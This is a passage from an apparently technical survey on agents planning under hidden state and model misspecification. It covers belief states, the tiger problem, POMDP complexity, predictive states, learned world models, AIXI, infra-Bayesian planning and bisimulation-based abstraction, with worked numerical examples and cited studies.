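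Suppose two agents have had different experiences but hold the same belief *b*. Under any plan, the probability of a series of future observations and rewards is the sum, over all states *s*, of *b*(*s*) times the probability of that series starting from *s*. How the world reached *s* doesn't matter, because the state by definition contains everything relevant to what follows. Each plan therefore gives both agents the same probabilities of future observations and rewards, so the same plan is best for both.

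The update formula also uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation. The belief therefore passes Kalman's test for a state, and a planner can treat it as the state of a new problem, one that the agent can always see. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent then appears to earn rewards just for believing that it is in a good state. But it can't choose optimistic beliefs to earn more, because the update formula determines what it believes.

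All of this requires the dynamics and sensor models to be correct. If either is misspecified, old observations may contain evidence of the error that the belief does not preserve.

An agent needs to remember more than the most probable state. An agent that is 51% sure of its location and one that is 99% sure may have the same best guess, but the first might do better to look for a landmark before setting off.

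### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small game to show when an agent should stop gathering information. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

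If the agent opens a door at once, it can expect (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points. If it listens once and opens the door on the other side, it can expect

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

If two reports agree, the probability that they are right is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. Opening the other door then earns about 6.7 points on average, before subtracting the penalty for listening.

Two conflicting reports cancel out, so only the *lead* matters, meaning how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The table is for an agent that plays once and opens a door as soon as it reaches a chosen lead.

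| Lead at which the agent opens | Probability of choosing the safe door | Expected points from opening | Average number of reports | Points after listening costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The agent should stop gathering reports at a lead of three. A perfectly reliable report could then raise its expected score from 9.4 to 10 points, but even one more ordinary report subtracts more than 0.6 points. The agent should therefore open the door despite a chance of about 1 in 183 that the tiger is behind it.

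The *value of information* is the expected reward of the best plan with the information minus that of the best plan without it. For an agent that must open a door immediately afterwards, the first report is worth −6.5 − (−45) = 38.5 points. A second report would be worth nothing to this agent. If it agreed with the first, the agent would open the same door as before, and if it disagreed, both doors would be equally bad, so switching would gain nothing. The second report has value only if the agent may go on listening, because the agent can then respond to a disagreement by listening again instead of opening a door too soon.

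Kaelbling and colleagues give a different stopping rule, a lead of two, because in their version the game never ends. After each opening the tiger moves to a random door, and later rewards count for less. More listening delays the next reward. Even without that discount, stopping at two earns about 1.08 points per step over a long series of games, compared with 0.98 for stopping at three. They find that the agent should wait for a lead of five if each report is right only 65% of the time.

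To follow the rule of two, the agent only needs a counter with five settings, from two ahead on the left to two ahead on the right. It does not need to store a probability, even though there are infinitely many possible beliefs about the tiger. An agent with little memory can sometimes act as well as one that keeps an exact belief.

Listening in the tiger game leaves the world unchanged, but Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, since any action may do both. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. The inputs to Moore's four-state machine also revealed something about its state while changing it.

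### The cost of finding the best plan

A plan for several steps needs an action for each possible observation along the way, so it branches like a tree. The tiger game has three actions and two observations, which gives 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, more than 14 million four-step plans and about 6 × 10¹⁴ five-step plans.

A planner can often discard most of them. The expected reward of any one plan is a weighted average of its rewards in the different states, so plotted against the belief it forms a straight line. Let *p* be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose that only one action remains. The three plans are then worth:

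- 110*p* − 100 for opening the right door
- 10 − 110*p* for opening the left door
- −1 for listening.

At each belief, the highest of these lines gives the best available reward. Listening is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. With two steps left, only five of the 27 plans are best for some belief. The curve these highest lines form never bulges upwards, so free information that leaves the world unchanged can't lower the expected reward of an agent with a correct model.

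Discarding plans does not remove the difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compared planning when the agent can always see the state with planning when it can't. When it can, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When it can't, planning over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost all computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. The paper also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent would most likely be unable to carry out the best plan with a reasonable amount of time and memory at each step.

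Even finding a plan whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, according to Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. They add that finding the best plan that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard, and that such a plan may be far worse than one that uses memory.

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan earns more than a given amount. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this by adapting an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. That result shows that no algorithm can decide for all such machines whether some string succeeds with more than a given probability. It applies to planning because a plan made without useful observations is a string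 of actions.

This is less of an obstacle when later rewards count for less. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, all the steps after step 200 together carry less than 0.004% of the total weight. A planner can therefore get as close as it likes to the best reward by choosing a long enough horizon and ignoring the steps beyond it. The undecidable cases are those where the best reward might exactly equal the given amount. Without discounting, even approximating the best reward is undecidable in general.

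An agent inside its world is also limited by its size. A complete description of the ring takes 100 bits, but an arbitrary belief about it is a list of 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities. An agent too small to store the state of its world is therefore far too small to store an arbitrary belief about that state. A counter is enough in the tiger game only because that game has two states and a simple structure.

### Observations that make planning easier

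The hardest cases contain observations that reveal almost nothing about the hidden state. Golowich and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on the sensors that would make planning easier regardless of the system's dynamics. They argue that people often can't change how a system behaves but can give it better sensors.

Take any two beliefs *b* and *b*′ about the current state, and let K*b* and K*b*′ be the probabilities they give to each possible reading. If ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, the condition is

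‖K*b* − K*b*′‖ ≥ γ‖*b* − *b*′‖,

for some fixed γ greater than 0. Different beliefs must therefore lead to noticeably different forecasts of the next reading. For listening in the tiger game, γ is 0.7. Golowich and colleagues call this condition *observability*, but it is stricter than Kalman's property of the same name, which allows an engineer to combine many readings. It is also not enough for every pair of states to give different readings, since two mixtures of states might still give the same ones.

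Under this condition, an agent gradually forgets a mistaken starting belief. Suppose one agent starts with the correct probabilities for *S* possible states and another starts by treating all the states as equally likely. Golowich and colleagues prove that after *t* steps the expected difference between their beliefs is at most

(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × *S*.

With γ at 0.7, this bound shrinks by 24% at every step. The agent can therefore plan almost as well from a short stretch of recent history as from all of it, and there are far fewer short histories to consider. The resulting algorithm takes *quasipolynomial* time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, this might mean about 10³⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰¹. Even 10³⁰ steps is far too many for any computer, so the result describes how the difficulty grows rather than providing a practical method. If a standard conjecture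 in complexity theory is true, no algorithm for these problems can be much faster.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu showed in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (November 2026) that a weaker condition is enough. They call a sensor *decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is at most 1 in 1,024, so at least one of the last ten guesses was almost certainly right.

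An agent that knew when the last correct guess happened could start from the guessed state and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time since that guess. These probabilities and the recent history give a good approximation to the full belief, even in problems where a mistaken belief is slow to fade. An algorithm can find the highest possible ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas finding the highest γ is NP-hard.

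Neither condition helps an agent whose sensors have far fewer readings than its world has states. Golowich and colleagues' condition can't hold at all in that case. Decodability can, but ρ can't exceed the number of readings divided by the number of states. The agent in the ring knows the values of 12 cells, so it can distinguish 4,096 patterns, and ρ is at most 2¹² / 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁸. The running time has ρ in the denominator of an exponent, so the guarantee is worthless here. These results are useful for small models of parts of the world. (What such a model can leave out belongs with abstraction.)

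Some infinite-horizon questions are decidable under a different condition, which is that every state has some chance of producing a reading that occurs in no other state. The agent's uncertainty then disappears from time to time. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports that for such problems an algorithm can decide, for example, whether the agent can reach a target state with at least a given probability.

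So far the agent has known the dynamics and the sensor model. If it has to learn them, hidden states can also increase the experience it needs. A burglar can find the code to a lock with six ten-position dials in at most 60 tries if each dial clicks when it is right, but may need a million if nothing happens until all six are right. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) notes that the experience an agent needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, but only polynomially if a few successive readings are enough to distinguish the hidden states. In the problems it studies, the agent can choose to measure the hidden part of the state, and this option is enough to meet that condition as long as the reward depends only on what the agent observes.

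### Predictive states

A belief state refers to things the agent may never see, such as the tiger's location. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative that refers only to actions and observations. A *test* is a series of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* summarises the past as predictions for a well-chosen set of tests, from which the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test.

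The machine with two hidden states, which switched with probability 0.1 and had a sensor that was right 80% of the time, needs only one test. Let *q* be the probability that the next reading is 1. The update rule is

- after a reading of 1, new *q* = 0.9 − 0.128/*q*
- after a reading of 0, new *q* = 0.1 + 0.128/(1 − *q*).

If *q* starts at 0.5, a reading of 1 raises it to 0.644. For any series of readings, the calculation gives the same forecast as Bayes' rule, but it has no terms for the hidden states.

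The agent in the tiger game could plan in the same way. If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the agent will hear it on the left with probability 0.15 + 0.7*p*. The rule "open the right door when *p* is above 0.9" therefore becomes "open the right door when the probability of hearing the tiger on the left is above 0.78".

A predictive state makes only distinctions that observations could reveal. Like an Umwelt, it would leave out the value of cell 61 for an agent that can see only cell 11 of the ring. The agent loses nothing by this if its rewards depend only on what it can observe.

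Predictive states mainly help with learning, because an agent can check a forecast of a reading against what happens but can't check a claim about a hidden state this way. They don't necessarily make the representation smaller, since a world with *n* hidden states may need as many as *n* tests, though never more.

### Recurrent memory as an approximate belief

A robot has neither a list of the world's states nor an exact model of how they change. Engineers can instead train a neural network to predict the robot's sensor readings after each action, and use the network's memory as a belief state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes such a memory as an approximation to the true belief state, limited by the memory's capacity and the training data.

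Dreamer, a well-known family of agents with learned world models, uses a *recurrent state-space model*. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that this model estimates the hidden state from the current observation and a memory that the network updates at every step. The network also learns to predict this estimate from the memory alone, before it receives the observation. The prediction and the later correction correspond to the two parts of the belief update. However, the network learns from observations and rewards, without being given the correct hidden states, so its memory is in this respect closer to a predictive state than to a list of probabilities.

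Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether such memories really come to resemble beliefs. He trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in problems where he could also calculate the exact belief. As training went on, the networks' memories came to share more information with the exact belief about variables that mattered for choosing actions, and less with the belief about variables that did not. Agents whose memories shared more with the belief also earned more reward. (Whether every capable agent must contain something of this kind belongs with competence.)

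In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well several learned models track moving objects that are out of view. Their test world is a square room with coloured blocks that move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and at each step it turns left, turns right, moves forward or does nothing. Each model received 70 images and then had to predict the following ones, given the agent's actions but no further images.

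Their own model stores its memory as a top-down map of the room. When the agent turns or moves, the map shifts to match. The map has several layers that slide at different velocities, so a moving block keeps moving in the memory after the agent has turned away. The table gives the average squared error in the predicted images.

| World model | Next 70 images | Next 210 images |
|---|---|---|
| Map with sliding layers | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
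| Map without sliding layers | 0.0076 | 0.0096 |
| Dreamer's recurrent model | 0.0164 | 0.0165 |
| Video generator that keeps only recent images | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |

The predictions of Dreamer's model soon blurred into overlapping blocks. The sliding map's low error shows that the first 70 images contained enough information for much sharper forecasts, so Dreamer's memory had either lost this information or failed to update it. Without the sliding layers, the map's error over the first 70 images was almost 13 times as large, because remembering where a block was is not enough once it has moved.

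Lillemark and colleagues also used the models for planning. The agent had to find a red block by comparing the predicted results of short series of moves. It ended an average of 0.25 units from the ideal distance with the sliding map, compared with 6.2 units with Dreamer's model. The test had only eight episodes, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The comparison also favours the sliding map because its designers built in much of what Dreamer's model had to learn from images, such as how the view changes when the agent turns. The results show that an ordinary recurrent memory did not learn to track the blocks under this training, but they don't show that it never could. Lillemark and colleagues have not yet tested their map in realistic surroundings, where objects bend and break and actions have less regular effects.

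Other designs have similar trouble. *WorldMemBench* (2026) compares nine video world models and finds that those good at preserving unchanging parts of a scene are not necessarily good at updating things that change out of view. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested Meta's V-JEPA 2, which fills in hidden parts of a video but has no recurrent memory. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or to one without it. One version's predictions were closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, but in none about 0.3 seconds later.

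Training can change this. At first, the same version almost never predicted that a ball would still be inside a box that had closed over it. After 3,000 further training steps on artificial scenes with balls and boxes, it predicted this every time.

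## Misspecification: when the true world is outside every hypothesis

A planner that doesn't know the dynamics can treat them as one more hidden fact. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it acts and observes. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is among these hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. If the assumption fails, the planner's model is *misspecified*, and the planner can't arrive at the truth however much evidence it gathers.

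### What AIXI assumes

AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent, makes the list of hypotheses as long as possible by including every program that could produce its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits has a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards every program whose output conflicts with what it has observed, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. No computer could do this calculation exactly.

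Having such a long list of hypotheses protects AIXI's forecasts even if none of them is true. Let a forecaster's loss on each observation be log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent started with weight *w* on a hypothesis, the probability it gives to any series of observations is at least *w* times the probability under that hypothesis. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the agent's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/*w*) more than the hypothesis's. A 20-bit program starts with weight 2⁻²⁰, so the difference is at most 20 bits in total, however many observations the series contains.

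AIXI's actions have no such protection. Demski and Garrabrant report that all existing optimality results for them assume realizability. One result assumes that the world was drawn at random according to AIXI's own starting weights, which makes AIXI optimal almost by definition. Another covers a version of AIXI that partly randomises its actions, but only in worlds that a program with access to coin tosses could simulate.

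### Why an embedded agent can't rely on realizability

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so none of them could correctly describe a world that contained AIXI.

Agents that run on real computers have a different problem. The true hypothesis may need more storage than the agent has. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that the physical world carries out far more computation than any agent in it could. A hypothesis may therefore be short enough to store but take too long to use. An agent can't use Bayes' rule to test a hypothesis if it can't work out what the hypothesis implies for its next reading.

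Mathematics is an extreme case. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that tried to learn mathematics by Bayes' rule would therefore start with no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs would swing wildly as it proved more theorems, instead of approaching reasonable estimates.

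If the world contains other agents, realizability may be contradictory. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot each predict the other's move correctly and play the move that beats it, because both would then win the same round. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle removes such contradictions by answering at random whenever a definite answer would make itself false, but the agents in this theory need unlimited computing power.

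### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A coin toss can show how misspecification affects an agent's beliefs. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. At first, the agent considers them equally likely.

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are one hypothesis's probability divided by the other's. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log-odds. Each tail subtracts the same amount. The belief therefore depends only on how many more heads than tails there have been.

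| Heads minus tails | Probability of the 60% hypothesis | Forecast for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% heads |
| 2 | 69.2% | 53.8% heads |
| 5 | 88.4% | 57.7% heads |
| 12 | 99.2% | 59.8% heads |
| −12 | 0.8% | 40.2% heads |

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails is a random walk. It tends to wander further from zero as the tosses accumulate, but it is certain to keep returning to zero. The chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of its hypotheses is 27% after 100 tosses and 91% after 10,000. A lead of 100 is ordinary after 10,000 tosses, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Later the lead disappears, and at some point the agent becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis. The swings get longer and more extreme with more evidence, and the belief never settles.

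The agent's forecasts are less bad than its beliefs, since they are never wrong by more than 10 percentage points, but its decisions can still be poor. Suppose that before each toss it may bet on either side, winning 90 cents if it is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong. When it is nearly sure of the 60% hypothesis, it expects to gain 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 14 cents by betting on heads, but it actually loses 5 cents on average. After its belief swings to the other hypothesis, it bets on tails and also loses an average of 5 cents a toss. It bets whenever heads or tails is ahead by at least two tosses, and its losses never lead it to suspect that both hypotheses are false.

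Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would solve the problem for this coin, but a longer list can also fail. Suppose an agent considers every possible bias and starts by treating them all as equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Suppose also that the results come in runs of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. After the 16 heads, the agent forecasts heads with probability 22/33, or two thirds, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. After those tails, its forecast for heads is down to 34%, and the next 64 tosses are all heads. The agent keeps forecasting poorly because its list contains every bias but no hypothesis in which the tosses follow a pattern.

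### The nearest hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 what happens to a misspecified belief when the observations are independent and their source never changes. Under mild conditions, the probability concentrates on whichever hypotheses are nearest to the truth. The distance from the true probabilities *p* to a hypothesis *q* is

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

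where the sum covers all possible observations *x*. This is the average extra loss per observation for someone who forecasts with *q* instead of the truth. (The logarithm is now a natural one, so the units differ from bits.)

For the fair coin, both hypotheses have a distance of 0.0204, so Berk's theorem does not imply that the belief will settle on either. If the coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the distances are 0.0166 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.0247 for the 40% one. The agent's belief in the 60% hypothesis then approaches certainty, although the hypothesis is wrong by nine percentage points.

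The nearest hypothesis is the best one on the list for forecasting, as measured by this loss. It may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose that in some town it rains on half of all days and, independently, the river floods on one day in 1,000. An agent has two hypotheses:

- Under A, it rains on 50% of days and the river floods on one day in 10,000.
- Under B, it rains on 60% of days and the river floods on one day in 1,000.

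The distance is 0.0014 for A and 0.0204 for B. A is closer because rain provides evidence every day and floods hardly ever do. Within a few years, the agent will almost certainly be convinced of A. If it is then offered protection that costs $1 a day and saves $5,000 in a flood, it will refuse, because under A the protection is worth only 50 cents a day. The protection is actually worth $5 a day, and an agent that had stayed with B would have bought it.

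Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may not match how often events occur, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what. Berk's theorem concerns observations that don't depend on the agent's actions. When an agent's actions partly determine what it observes, a false belief can stop it from trying the action that would refute that belief.

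### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, think misspecification is normal for learning agents. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this view the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their statement that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment." Such an agent may have no room for the best fixed solution, in which case it should keep revising an approximate one to suit its present circumstances. This strategy is known as *tracking*.

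Earlier work usually represented the big world by limiting the agent's memory or computing power by hand. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. Their *universal-local environment* has two properties:

- It is *computationally universal*, meaning that its dynamics can carry out any computation.
- It is *uniformly local*, meaning that the same rule applies everywhere and each part's next state depends only on a finite neighbourhood.

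Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. The ring of 100 cells has a similar local rule but is far too small and simple to be universal.

The agent is a finite pattern in this environment, with an input region, an output region and an internal state. The environment's own dynamics update all three. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that affects the internal state passes through the input region, the agent is equivalent to a planner that partially observes a world with infinitely many possible states. Its capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, so however large the agent is, there is some behaviour it can't produce.

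They then propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call *interactivity*. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a series of inputs and outputs,

interactivity = *K*(future) − *K*(future, given the past).

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from earlier experience.

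Lewandowski and colleagues mainly show that an agent that maximises interactivity is limited by its capacity, so a larger agent can always achieve more, and that it does worse if it stops learning. The proof of the first claim assumes that the agent generates all of its own behaviour, but that behaviour includes inputs from the environment. An environment could feed even a tiny agent a long random series and then repeat it, and the agent would score highly on the interactivity formula. The second claim follows largely from how they measure interactivity in practice. They compare the errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, so the difference is zero if learning stops. The result therefore applies to agents that pursue this goal, and doesn't show that an agent with some other goal must learn for ever.

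The experiments leave out the environment altogether. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step:

1. A neural network, the policy, plans 10 actions ahead.
2. A frozen copy of a simple linear predictor forecasts these actions, and a second copy forecasts them while learning from each one.
3. The policy changes so as to increase the frozen copy's errors relative to the learning copy's.
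4. The agent takes one action, and the real predictor learns from it.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared linear policy networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums, with non-linear ones, whose layers also set negative values to zero, as many modern networks do. Both types had up to four layers. The linear networks maintained their interactivity and produced actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. Widening them raised their score slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot. The non-linear networks soon deteriorated, producing actions with no predictable structure.

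This is evidence that common networks can be bad at learning continually, even with complete control over what they experience. But the training method involves calculating how to change a four-layer policy over 10 steps, which is like training a network 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the difference.

### Planning against a set of worlds

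In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it is true if the real distribution is in the set. The agent assigns no probabilities within a set. It chooses the action whose lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set is highest.

In the coin example, the agent could adopt the single hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% and may vary from toss to toss. This is true of the fair coin. In the worst case, a bet on either side loses 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 90 = 24 cents on average, so the agent refuses both bets and avoids the steady loss of 5 cents.

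Appel and Kosoy illustrate the idea with a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it are harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier, so the robot's model includes only a set of possibilities for them.

A worst-case planner needs a new way to update, because simply discarding the cases it has ruled out can make it abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. The agent can bet that the next ball drawn will be red or yellow, or that it will be black or yellow. In the worst case, the first bet wins with probability one third. The second always wins with probability two thirds, so the agent chooses it. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply discards the yellow cases, the chance of black could be anything from zero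 to two thirds, while the chance of red is at least one third, so it would want to switch to the first bet.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by still counting the expected reward from the discarded cases. For each distribution, the agent adds the reward it would have expected from a yellow ball. Staying with black is still worth two thirds under every distribution, while switching to red is worth one third in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

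The theory also has guarantees for learning. *Regret* is the difference between the reward an agent could have expected and the reward it got. Appel and Kosoy measure it against the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis. For a problem with *S* states and *A* actions, in *T* episodes of *H* steps each, they prove that total regret grows no faster than about

*H* √(*S*³*AT*),

apart from logarithmic factors. Regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many episodes cut this bound to about a tenth. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee applies to the most favourable of them. If the coin's chance of heads really is between 58% and 60%, and the agent has that hypothesis too, its winnings will approach at least 10 cents a toss.

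This guarantee is weaker than matching the best plan in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy note that for some problems of this kind the stronger guarantee would require regret that grows exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a similar bound. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies a simpler problem, also leaves the question of efficiency open.

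Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* and tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One machine gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the machine that gives points more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which machine was which, but not to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

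| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the second row, the Bayesian agent lost 1,000 points at least once in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In the third row, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it as much regret as choosing the worse machine 99 times would.

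Aryal and colleagues present the method as a response to misspecification, but realizability held in this test. The true world was among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses, and the agent's error was in its prior, which gave that risky world a probability of only 1%. The test therefore shows that worst-case planning protects an agent from a badly wrong prior, but not how either agent would cope with a danger that neither agent's hypotheses included.

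Another of their experiments shows a different drawback. One machine's chance of paying is between 30% and 70%, the other's is between 40% and 80%, and both chances may change within those ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second machine because its worst case is better, even if the first has paid more often for a thousand steps. This is sensible if an opponent controls the machines but wasteful otherwise.

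The agent's designer must also choose how large to make the sets. The set of all possible coins contains the real one, but an agent that used only this set would refuse every bet it could lose. A narrower set supports better decisions but is more likely to leave out the real coin.

### Approximate models and tracking

A false model can still work well. No weather model describes the atmosphere exactly, yet forecasts have improved for decades. Some theorems show that an agent's regret per step is small if its model is close to the truth. Appel and Kosoy point out that these results typically need the model to be accurate in every state, whereas real approximations often fail outside the conditions they were made for.

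The big world hypothesis suggests that approximate models succeed anyway because people and machines keep correcting them. In the coin example, suppose the agent keeps its two false hypotheses but shrinks its log-odds by 10% before counting each new toss, so that old evidence gradually fades. The log-odds then typically stay within about 0.93 of zero, and the agent's forecasts usually lie between 46% and 54% heads, closer to the truth than either hypothesis. If the coin were replaced by one that landed heads 40% of the time, the agent would adjust within a few dozen tosses, whereas a strict Bayesian whose past evidence strongly favored the other hypothesis might need thousands.

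Forgetting reduces the damage from a false model but doesn't correct the model. With a fair coin, this agent would still make the losing bet a little over half the time. Forgetting also prevents the agent from becoming sure of a true hypothesis. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the agent's average log-odds correspond to a belief of only 69% in that hypothesis.

Tracking also doesn't always require an agent to keep learning the dynamics. Neural networks that forecast hurricanes can use the same learned dynamics for every forecast, while forecasters supply a new estimate of the atmosphere's state each time. This works as long as the weather keeps roughly following the patterns in the training data. When those patterns change, or when an agent moves to a part of the world where its approximation is poor, it also needs to revise its learned dynamics.

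*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic view, the *Platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024). According to this view, neural networks become more alike as they grow, because large networks favour simple explanations and fewer of these fit the data. The networks might converge on a model of the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in such a model could then act in the real world without further learning. However, agreement between networks would be weak evidence of this, since networks that learn from similar data can share mistakes. If the world stays too big for any network, the agent must continually decide which knowledge to keep and which to forget.

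## Abstraction: which details a plan can leave out

An agent too small to model its whole world can still plan well if it leaves out the right details. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with 10 positions and 20 flickering lights. It always knows its position, can move left or right, and earns a point for every step it spends at position 10. Each light is on or off, so there are 10 × 2²⁰ = 10,485,760 states. A table of the chances of getting from each state to every other would have about 10¹⁴ entries for each action. But if the lights affect neither the robot's movement nor its reward, the robot can ignore them and plan with 10 states and 100 entries per action.

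### Merging states exactly

A *bisimulation* is a way of sorting states into groups so that, for every action, any two states in the same group

- give the same expected reward, and
- have the same probability of leading to each group.

Grouping the corridor's states by position meets both conditions. The second concerns only groups, so the lights can follow any pattern among themselves and can even respond to the robot, for example by coming on as it passes, as long as they don't affect where it goes or the reward it gets.

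According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), bisimulation comes from work by Milner and Park in 1980 and 1981 on concurrency, the study of processes that run at the same time. Every system has a trivial bisimulation that puts each state in its own group, so the useful one is the coarsest. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Dean and Givan adapted a method for simplifying finite machines to find this coarsest bisimulation. In the corridor, the method starts with two groups, position 10 and everywhere else. Within the second group, only states at position 9 can reach the reward in one move, so they become a separate group. Position 8 then splits off because it leads to position 9, and so on. After eight splits there are 10 groups, and the lights never cause a split. The algorithm can work from a compact description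 of the corridor without listing all 10 million states.

Bisimulation is stricter than the sensory equivalence that defines an Umwelt. In Ay and Löhr's five-state example, bisimulation separates states 1 and 4, although no sensor readings could distinguish them. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) show that how the two notions relate depends on how much the agent can observe.

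Exact merging also fails when states differ even slightly. If glare from each pattern of lights made the wheels slip slightly more or less often, no two patterns would be exactly alike, and the robot would again have to distinguish all 10 million states. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies groups of states that are only nearly alike. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that finding the smallest model that is correct to within a given error is NP-hard. However, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two models are exactly equivalent.

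### Getting only the values right

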